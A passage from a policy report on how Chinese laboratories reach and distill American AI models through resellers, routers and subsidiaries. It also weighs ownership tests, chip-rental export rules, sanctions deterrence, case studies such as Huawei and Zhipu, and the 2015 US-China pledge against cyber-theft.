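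Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagree about what should disqualify such a customer. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions where it doesn't sell, "regardless of where they operate", as RTÉ reported. Those regions include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel a firm to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the firm can't easily resist even if it operates abroad.

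OpenAI pays more attention to location. It blocks mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its safeguards. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access", it told the Financial Times, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. Google serves customers in Hong Kong and Singapore and relies on a usage policy that bans distillation.

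| Provider | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No | No, if more than half Chinese-owned |
| OpenAI | No | No | In some cases |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic has the strictest rule and has published by far the largest counts of Chinese use. That doesn't prove the rule failed, because Anthropic may look harder and publish more than its rivals. But a company that can't buy Claude under its own name has a reason to use a reseller, which hides its name from Anthropic. OpenAI's approach keeps more of these customers visible, but it also gives a distiller good data until somebody notices.

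A recent case supports Anthropic's premise that Beijing's power over a company extends beyond China's borders. Beijing forced Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, even though Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Yet a test that looks for a parent company in China would probably have missed Manus.

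### Cloud platforms and routing services

A Singapore company can also buy Claude through Amazon's cloud service, in which case its requests go to Amazon instead of Anthropic. Amazon knows the account, the payment method and the text of every prompt, while Anthropic may see little or nothing. Anthropic can insist that its ownership rule applies to these customers too, but Amazon has to check whether they comply.

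Amazon, Google and Microsoft must follow American law, including any sanctions order, wherever their customers are. But they have less reason than model developers to look for distillation. According to CNAS, their strategies don't depend on any one model staying ahead, and they also host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. This may understate their interest in detecting it, since Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

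Privacy is the harder obstacle, because a bank or a hospital may choose a cloud platform for its promise to keep prompts from the model's developer. The Stored Communications Act, a US statute, also restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers, with an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. CNAS says nobody has settled how far that exception covers sharing signs of distillation across the industry.

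Routing services such as OpenRouter and Eden AI give programmers one API for models from many companies. A programmer might use one to pick the cheapest model for each task, or to keep an application running when a provider has an outage. The router can send requests under its own credentials, so the provider sees the router instead of the customer. If a campaign uses models from several providers through a router, each provider receives only part of the campaign's requests.

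The router holds the records that would connect a request to a customer, but CNAS notes that the router has no obligation to share them. It also loses revenue whenever it turns a request away. OpenRouter lets users restrict themselves to models whose developers permit distillation, but this helps only users who want to follow the rules. Some programmers instead run routing software on their own machines, so no routing company holds any records, although they still need an account with each provider.

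### Resellers and second-hand answers

"Transfer stations" are businesses that resell access without the provider's authorisation. CNAS scanned the internet for the software that many of them use and found a disproportionate share of it in Hong Kong and Singapore. The most successful Claude reseller on China's online marketplaces had completed more than 50,000 transactions.

A reseller that forwards requests can see the prompts and knows who pays, though one that only sells login details may see very little. Resellers have good reason not to look closely. One large operator lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses for accounts it expects providers to close. The operator also claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. This claim is advertising and could refer to a few employees with company cards, but the Financial Times reported that the same three companies were customers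 of OpenAI and Google through Singapore.

The House committee on competition with China found that major resellers send traffic over networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom, both state-owned. CNAS concludes that prompts and answers therefore reach companies that must cooperate with China's security services. The concern is better founded for the resellers, which can read what they forward. A carrier that moves encrypted traffic can see who is communicating with whom and how much data they exchange, but usually not the text.

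The reseller can also keep a copy of every prompt and answer and sell the collection. A laboratory that buys these logs never opens an account, sends a request or accepts any terms, so the provider's customer checks can't detect it. Only the seller knows who the buyer is. Privacy laws in China, Hong Kong and Singapore may apply if the logs contain personal information, but they protect the people who typed the prompts, not the provider.

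There is little public evidence on the size of this trade, but the logs would have some value. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities collected about a million ChatGPT conversations for WildChat, a dataset they published in 2024, by offering free access to people who agreed to share what they wrote. A buyer of such logs gets only what users happened to ask, whereas a distiller with its own access can prompt the model thousands of times on one skill. Logs from resellers might be better than most because many of their customers are programmers.

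### One request from Beijing

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing wants an American model's answers. It pays a reseller in Hong Kong, which passes the laboratory's requests to a small software company in Singapore. The Singapore company has local owners and an ordinary account with the American provider.

| Party | Law that applies | Duty to find out who is behind the request | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
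| Beijing laboratory | Chinese law, including the ban on getting data by fraud | None | Its own purpose, the prompts and the answers |
| Hong Kong reseller | Hong Kong law on fraud and computer crime | None specific to AI services | Who pays, and the text it forwards |
| Singapore company | Singapore law and its contract with the provider | Under the contract, it must not resell access or serve excluded customers | The reseller's payments and the text |
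| American provider | US law, including any sanctions | No general duty, but it risks a penalty if it serves a blocked party | The Singapore company's name, its payment details and the text |

The provider sees the text of every request, so it might notice the distillation, but it has no direct way to learn who ordered it. The reseller knows but has no duty to tell anyone. The Singapore company has clearly broken its contract. Whether it also committed a crime depends largely on what it told the provider when it opened the account.

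No one in the chain has broken US export rules, because the model's answer isn't an export. The request would also pass Anthropic's ownership test, since the Singapore company isn't Chinese-owned. If the company were the laboratory's subsidiary, Anthropic would refuse it, but OpenAI might accept it. If the company bought access to the model through a cloud platform, the provider might not see the text.

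If the Treasury blocked the laboratory, the provider would risk a fine even though it had dealt only with a company in Singapore. The Treasury considers a company's precautions when it sets penalties, so asking the Singapore company about its customers would count in the provider's favour.

### What Microsoft's lawsuit reached

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. Members of the network had collected stolen keys to Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of people without their consent.

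The judge let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. American companies run much of the internet's address system, so Microsoft didn't need another government's help. The seizure also gave Microsoft evidence about the people involved. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, but it withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

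Through the suit, Microsoft took a website from the defendants and identified some of them within about two months, which is quick for a case in five countries. Getting the defendants to pay or change their conduct is much harder. Courts in Hong Kong and England generally enforce a foreign money judgment only against someone who was present in the foreign country or took part in the case there. A defendant in Hong Kong who ignored the Virginia court could probably force Microsoft to start a new case in Hong Kong, and Microsoft has no practical way to reach a defendant in Iran.

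Microsoft also had a simpler case than Anthropic would have against a transfer station. The keys belonged to paying customers who hadn't agreed to their use, and Microsoft owned the service and its records. A reseller with paid accounts in its own name would have more to argue in its defense. CNAS uses the case to show the limits of enforcement and adds that resellers can re-form under new corporate names.

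### The same problem with chips

The chip rentals that led to the November rule are the same kind of routing. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia by late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The practice had grown steadily after Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

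The US government has done far more about access to chips through foreign subsidiaries and rented computing than about routed access to models. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore needs a licence, as its parent does. The rule BIS released on 16 November extends the same test to rented computing above a set limit. It covers access through an intermediary, and BIS expects records of whether each data-centre customer has direct or indirect Chinese owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

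A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule came out just as President Trump began a trip to China to meet Xi Jinping.

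According to WilmerHale, the five-country licence requirement doesn't apply when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption doesn't cover renting out the chips, so an American company still needs a licence to provide Chinese customers with more than the permitted amount of computing from a foreign data centre.

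BIS made one exception, which lets data centres serve Chinese companies' "commercial recommender systems" (systems that rank products or videos for users) if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content, so a Chinese shopping site can use it to keep its foreign servers but not to train a chatbot there.

Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips, but not to buy answers that OpenAI's models produce on the same chips. China's draft export controls, published in October 2026, make a similar distinction. They would restrict the transfer of some Chinese models abroad, but a social media account linked to Chinese state television said that API access and web applications would stay free of controls, even when they use a restricted model.

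### What the remedies would cost

The new chip rule obliges companies to ask who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits, as The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) puts it. AI providers could ask the same questions, but they have many more customers to ask. The chip rule starts to apply at about 760 Nvidia H100s. If each rents for $2 an hour, a customer at the limit spends

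$$760 \times \$2 \times 8{,}760 \approx \$13 \text{ million}$$

a year, and a data centre can afford to investigate a customer of that size. In the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June 2026, about 25,000 fraudulent accounts shared nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. That is fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude all day might reach in a few weeks. A provider that checked only its heaviest users would miss most of these accounts.

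Identity checks would therefore have to cover many ordinary users. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through the API. This stops people who open accounts under invented names, but it would not stop the Singapore company in the example, which is a real company with valid documents. Some honest customers don't have an accepted document, and others, such as journalists in authoritarian countries, have good reasons not to give one to an AI company.

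Ownership tests cost ordinary users less, because they apply only to companies. They are easy to run on a subsidiary that shares Alibaba's name and much harder on a chain of holding companies. Suppose a group in Hangzhou owns 60 percent of a Cayman Islands company, which owns 60 percent of a Singapore firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the group

$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36,$$

or 36 percent, which is below Anthropic's threshold. The Treasury doesn't multiply under its own 50 percent rule. It treats the Cayman company as wholly under the group's ownership and counts its full 60 percent, so the Singapore firm would fall within the rule. A provider has to choose between these methods, and it also needs the facts. Singapore and Hong Kong both make companies record who holds more than 25 percent of them, but the public can't consult those records.

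The test can also exclude companies that nobody suspects of distillation. Read literally, Anthropic's rule excludes Volvo Cars in Sweden, which is majority-owned by Geely of Hangzhou, and Riot Games, the Los Angeles studio that Tencent owns. Anthropic also expected to lose revenue, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). OpenAI's objection to judging customers by nationality is strongest in cases like Volvo's, where the Chinese owner runs an ordinary business and the users are engineers in Gothenburg.

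Requiring intermediaries to disclose their customers' identities would come closest to identifying the Beijing laboratory. American banks that pass on a transfer of $3,000 or more must already send the payer's name to the next bank. A similar rule for AI would require routers and resellers to attach the customer's identity, or at least a stable code for that customer, to each request. The Atlantic Council wants disclosure of the real owners of every reseller and business customer in the chain. It cites the Israeli spyware company QuaDream, which used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it.

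Providers could require lawful routers to verify their customers' identities without any new law, because a router would lose much of its business if it lost access to the leading American models. The routers' customers would give up some privacy and probably pay more. When large banks came under pressure to know their customers' customers, many stopped serving smaller banks in poor countries because checking them cost more than the business was worth. AI providers might likewise stop serving small routers or whole countries.

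Washington has much less power over a reseller in Hong Kong. CNAS recommends formal diplomatic requests to the governments of the places where resellers concentrate, legal-assistance requests against particular operators, and Entity List designations. The designations wouldn't bar providers from serving resellers, however. If Hong Kong and Singapore closed the resellers down, distillers would lose a supplier, but so would many Chinese programmers, researchers and translators who break the providers' rules only because they want to use the models in their work.

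## Do one-country measures change behaviour, and what do they cost?

Whether a laboratory goes on copying after Washington threatens it depends on what it expects to lose. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in these terms in 1968. If $p$ is the probability that copying brings a sanction, $L$ the loss the sanction would cause and $G$ the gain from copying, a company that cares only about money holds back when

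$$pL > G.$$

Just Security bases its case for sanctions on this comparison, arguing that distillers expect a high benefit at almost no cost. Nobody has measured the benefit, the chance of a sanction or the loss it would cause, so the numbers here are invented to show how the three interact. Suppose a campaign saves a laboratory $50 million in research, after subtracting what it paid for the answers, and losing all American chips, cloud computing and models would cost it $1 billion. The threat of sanctions would then deter the laboratory if it put the chance of being sanctioned above 5 percent. But a sanctioned company looks for replacements, and each one it finds reduces the loss.

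| What the laboratory can still get | Loss from the sanction | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | 5% |
| Chinese chips, which make up 40% of the loss | $600 million | 8.3% |
| Also rented chips in other countries, which make up half of the remainder | $300 million | 16.7% |
| Also answers from open-weight models and other providers, which make up a third of what is then left | $200 million | 25% |

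If replacements covered more than 95 percent of the loss, even a certain sanction wouldn't deter the laboratory.

The inequality also assumes that a company that doesn't copy is safe, and Chinese AI companies have reason to doubt that. A panel approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, before Anthropic had accused the company of anything, and a State Department official said that year that the company supported China's military, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). Only the extra risk from copying deters a laboratory. If it thinks it has a 30 percent chance of being listed anyway and a 35 percent chance if it distils, copying adds 5 points. If listing would cost it $200 million, the expected cost of copying is $10 million, against a gain of $50 million. This supports the part of Just Security's plan that tells each laboratory how to get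 a penalty lifted, though that promise means little unless Washington also leaves compliant companies alone.

The probability of being listed has been low so far. When the panel's approvals became public in June 2026, BIS had added nobody to the list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. At least 75 Chinese companies in chips, chipmaking equipment and AI were waiting to be added. BIS resumed listing Chinese-linked companies in November, but for diverting chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump also suggested that month that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could be sold to China in two or three years, which would limit how long part of the loss lasts.

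American developers can instead reduce the gain from copying. If their defences cut it from $50 million to $5 million, the probability needed in the bottom row of the table falls from 25 percent to 2.5 percent. There are signs that this is happening. Zhipu (Z.AI) missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models as answers from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to get, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). The defences changed which companies' models Moonshot copied, and perhaps how well it copied them, but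 it didn't stop.

### What past sanctions achieved

The best-known tally of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, whose third edition (2007) covers 204 cases since the First World War. It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. By that measure, 34 percent of all cases succeeded, as did 51 percent of those with modest aims.

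The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted five. He thought military force had decided 18 of the others, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded. Elliott replied that Pape's standard was too strict because it required sanctions to work without other pressure. By contrast, Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that counts of imposed sanctions understate success, because the most effective sanctions are threats that never have to be carried out, and these counts miss most of them.

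Asking a company to stop using false accounts is a modest aim, so 51 percent is the more relevant figure, if either is, but I would not rely on it.

Nearly all of those targets were governments, which can decide to change a policy, whereas a sanction over distillation would put pressure on companies whose government says they did nothing wrong.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American suppliers of Chinese companies on US export-control lists, such as the Entity List, with similar exporters to China in the same industry and size group, over the three years before and after each listing. The suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies. They also dropped other Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often and signed up 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones, probably because they feared that those customers would pass the goods on to listed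 companies. They did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. Around each announcement, their share prices fell about 2.5 percent more than market movements explained, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profit and employment also fell.

Investment did not fall significantly. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that this is evidence against the worst fear about export controls, a "death spiral" in which lost sales reduce research funding and the next generation of products then sells less.

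The listed companies made up for some of what they lost by forming new ties with Chinese suppliers and spending more with foreign companies outside the controls. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that listed companies produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they collaborated less with American inventors, though companies that already held many patents suffered less. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found that sanctions hurt the targets and their customers, while Chinese firms further up the supply chain became more productive and more original. If that pattern held, a sanction on Moonshot would hurt Moonshot and help Huawei, which makes the chips Moonshot would have to buy instead.

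All three studies measure how a listing affects companies, but none measures whether it deterred anyone else, which the deterrence argument depends on.

### Jinhua, Huawei and Zhipu

BIS has used the Entity List once in a case about copying. In October 2018 it listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, and two days later prosecutors charged the company with stealing trade secrets from the American chipmaker Micron. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's new factory stalled before it reached mass production. Very few companies anywhere made the equipment, so Jinhua had almost no way to replace what it lost. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua itself in February 2024, after the listing had already damaged the company.

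Huawei's record shows how much the effect of one-country measures depends on third countries. BIS put the company on its Entity List in May 2019 over sales to Iran. Its revenue still rose, from 859 billion yuan that year to 891 billion in 2020, helped by temporary licences and by chips from Taiwan. In 2020 BIS extended its control to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Revenue fell to 637 billion yuan in 2021, partly because Huawei had to sell its Honor phone business, but recovered to 862 billion by 2024.

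In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Beijing took this as proof that US export controls had failed. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said they were working because the chip was years behind American ones, according to CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*. They may both be right, because the controls set Huawei back years but also gave it a reason to build the Ascend processors that Chinese AI laboratories now use. The sanctions on Huawei have therefore made the next sanction on a laboratory less effective.

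Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. It has since published competitive open-weight models, raised more than half a billion dollars on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. The use of Claude that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu came a year and a half after the listing. This shows that the threat of listing does little to deter a company that is already listed. It isn't a clean test of deterrence, though, because the listing wasn't about copying and BIS never offered to lift it in return for good conduct.

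Better defences and the November rule on renting chips together seem to have slowed Zhipu. A source told Reuters that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. It has dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to GSMinfo, and is looking for capacity in Europe.

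These forecasts come from unnamed people, and companies have an interest in blaming Washington for delays, but they fit what analysts expect. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that losing American models' answers mostly affects post-training, and so the smaller releases between flagships, while losing rented chips affects the large pre-training runs. He expects the gap with American models to widen at first and China's industry to become less vulnerable later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

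Listed companies have also continued operating under other names. After BIS listed the server maker Sugon in 2019, its leaders set up a new company, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customers, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025. An AI laboratory would find this harder than a server maker, because its business depends heavily on its name and its researchers.

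### How Beijing can answer

China's strongest reply has come outside AI, through limits on mineral exports. In December 2024 it retaliated against American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. It restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and more that October. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, and its controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The two governments then agreed a truce, and China suspended the ban.

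This gives Beijing a deterrent, and it has worked better than Washington's. Fear of escalation kept DeepSeek off the Entity List. A mineral ban would also hurt the wrong companies from the American point of view. Anthropic and OpenAI sell almost nothing in China, so they have little to lose there, while chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers would run short of materials over a dispute about AI models.

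Beijing is cautious too. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule on renting chips. But a week later the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban, though only to 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that this roughly matches the end of the tariff truce on 10 January. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks that new limits on rare earths would end the truce and that China would do better to try to persuade the friendlier members of Trump's team, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

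China can also punish companies that obey American orders. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze property in China, refuse visas and forbid dealings with people who help to make or carry out measures it considers discriminatory. Chinese companies can sue those who carry out such measures. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* mentions that Beijing tightened the system in March 2025. An AI developer with no assets in China can ignore such a lawsuit, but a cloud company with data centres in both Virginia and Beijing might be penalised in one country for obeying the other.

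The draft export controls of October 2026 would give Beijing another way to apply pressure, one that affects AI directly. If Beijing used them to keep China's best new models at home, American start-ups that build on Chinese open weights would be among the first to suffer. China would also lose influence, since its laboratories have won users abroad by offering free models.

### What other countries do

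A sanction can disrupt a foreign company's online services through its software provider. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft, and within days Nayara's staff lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) found no sign that the EU had ordered this. EU law forbids making "economic resources" available to a sanctioned company, and under the European Commission's guidance, services can count. Microsoft has staff and subsidiaries in Europe, so its safest course was to suspend the service before checking whether the law required it. Nayara sued in Delhi, India's government said that it does not recognise unilateral sanctions, and Microsoft restored the accounts just before the hearing.

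A sanction on a Chinese laboratory could have the same side effect. American providers, afraid of a fine, might drop any customer in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur who looked remotely connected to the laboratory. In the Nayara case, Microsoft, which has a large business in India, reversed its decision within days of a lawsuit. A small customer in a small market would have much less bargaining power, so the provider's caution might last longer.

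Governments had begun to worry about losing access to American AI before the US order that shut off Anthropic's best models in June 2026, and the order made the problem urgent. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be shut off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. That month the European Commission presented a plan to sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance and require public bodies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Its vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, doubts that the plan can achieve this, because a service with European owners may still run on American chips and models. Some G7 governments asked for a trusted-partner channel, so at least in the short run they wanted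 secure access more than independence.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis, and that possibility led Europe to build Galileo at great expense. Few countries can build their own alternative in AI, because the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power.

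Chinese open-weight models are the cheaper way to guard against losing access to American ones. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expects much of the world to prefer them to American frontier models, "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The same week, 35 countries signed a US-led declaration on AI, and an Emirati minister said it was too early to tell how the June order would affect demand for American technology. So far the shift is a forecast by informed people, and price would push buyers toward Chinese models even without a sanction. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that Beijing could restrict future models, just as Washington restricted Anthropic's.

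No one can recall a model's weights once they are published. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's full weights within eleven days of launching it, so a sanction meant to stop their spread would have had to take effect before then. The US agencies' advisory did not come until September. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't keep it from attempting cyberattacks. In one test, which simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, finished it in six or seven of ten. Blocking Moonshot now might delay its next model, but K3 would still work for anyone who has the weights.

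### The case for acting alone

One government can act much faster than a group of governments. The rule on renting chips took effect three days after BIS released it. Foreign companies complied before their governments had agreed to anything. GSMinfo, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop delivering servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Data centres in the region are already sounding out American customers to replace the Chinese ones.

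The dollar gives Washington similar reach. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed to cut a Swiss bank, MBaer, off from American banks. The day after the proposal, which was never finalised, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, Chavez recounts. MBaer was already in trouble at home, and a bank needs dollars more than a laboratory does, but a laboratory that raises money from foreign investors and charges foreign customers by card would still be hurt by losing access to dollars. A threat on this scale would make $L$ in the inequality much larger than the Entity List does.

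Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott also found that wider cooperation among sanctioning countries didn't reliably make sanctions more successful, partly because governments tend to form coalitions when their aims are hardest to achieve.

The remaining argument is that other countries will follow a first mover. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar controls the next year. According to CEPA, this took months of intense American pressure, and the resulting controls only partly matched the American ones, lacking their rules on end use and personnel. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile Dutch and Japanese machines. A laboratory could likewise use the early phases of Just Security's plan to collect answers while doing so is still legal. Followers would also be harder to find, because the Dutch and Japanese governments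 had to restrain only a handful of equipment makers they already knew well, whereas Singapore would have to find out who is behind thousands of ordinary software accounts.

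## What became of the 2015 pledge against commercial cyber-theft?

The United States has threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over theft before, and in 2015 it secured a pledge from China without imposing any. On 25 September that year, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would hack companies to help its own firms compete. Security firms then saw less Chinese hacking of American companies, but the decline had begun more than a year before the announcement. By 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking the pledge.

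### The threat behind the promise

Every large intelligence service spies on foreign governments, and the United States treats this as normal, but it objects when a government steals from a foreign company and gives the results to a domestic competitor. For years almost no other government accepted this distinction. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*, it appeared in neither binding law nor nonbinding declarations, and Edward Snowden's leaks from June 2013 made it harder to win support for it. The leaks indicated that the NSA had targeted the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, Chinese telecoms firms and European trade negotiators, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. American officials answered that the agency gave its findings to policymakers, not to American companies. That answer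 is less persuasive in China, where the state owns many of the biggest companies and helping a firm can amount to helping the state.

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced years of theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, and in May 2014 US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with 31 counts. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims. One officer allegedly stole Westinghouse's designs for nuclear-plant piping while the company was building four reactors in China and negotiating with a state-owned firm over technology transfer. The unit allegedly assigned another to build a secret database about the steel industry for a state-owned company, which is just the kind of commercial spying the United States condemns. Beijing summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation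 on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). None of the five has stood trial.

In April 2015 Obama signed Executive Order 13694, which lets the Treasury freeze the assets of foreigners who profit from hacked trade secrets. The White House leaked that it was considering sanctions on Chinese companies, and nine days before the pledge was announced, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures. China reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at Washington's request before Xi arrived (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*). As of that October, the Treasury had not used the order against anyone.

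### What the two governments promised

The pledge reads the same in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit and in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), apart from the order of the countries' names. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business data, with the intent of giving companies or industries a competitive advantage. The pledge is a political commitment, not a treaty.

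"Conduct" covers a government's own hackers. "Knowingly support" covers outsiders whom a government helps, and it is a loose standard. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama recounted that Xi had said he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but he expected each government not to sponsor theft and, when it learned of private thieves, to take the matter seriously and help enforce the law.

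The theft clause doesn't require a government to act on thefts it knows about, so one that does nothing hasn't clearly broken it. A separate clause commits both governments to cooperate, as far as their own laws allow, with requests to investigate cybercrime and to curb malicious activity coming from their territory. Xi had gone further in Seattle three days earlier, when he promised that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form" or encourage others to do so.

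The pledge covers only "cyber-enabled" theft, meaning theft by computer, so a government that bribes an engineer to walk out with a drive probably hasn't broken it.

The intent requirement causes the most trouble. A government that steals a jet-engine design breaks the pledge if it wants the design for an airliner, but not if it wants it for its air force. Many stolen files would serve either purpose, and security researchers can usually see what a hacker took but not how it was used. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, points out that neither leader said where the line between national security and commercial theft lay. Trump's first administration then blurred it further by describing economic security as part of national security, which gave Chinese officials an argument for treating commercial technology as a legitimate target.

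A second White House fact sheet from the same day, on economic relations, contains a broader clause that gets much less attention. In it, both countries affirm that states should not conduct or knowingly support "misappropriation of intellectual property" to benefit their companies, with no mention of computers. The clause also says that neither states nor companies should use "illegal methods" to profit from technology or business advantages, and it is the only part of the 2015 texts on theft that covers companies' own conduct. Its language is weaker, since the governments only "affirm" what states "should" do, whereas in the hacking pledge they "agree" on what they will not do.

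The United States and China set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue, which was to meet twice a year, to check on requests for help with hacking cases. The dialogue met in December 2015 and June 2016, and the hotline was running by August 2016. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one that met only once, in October 2017, when the two governments reaffirmed the 2015 understanding.

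### How the pledge spread

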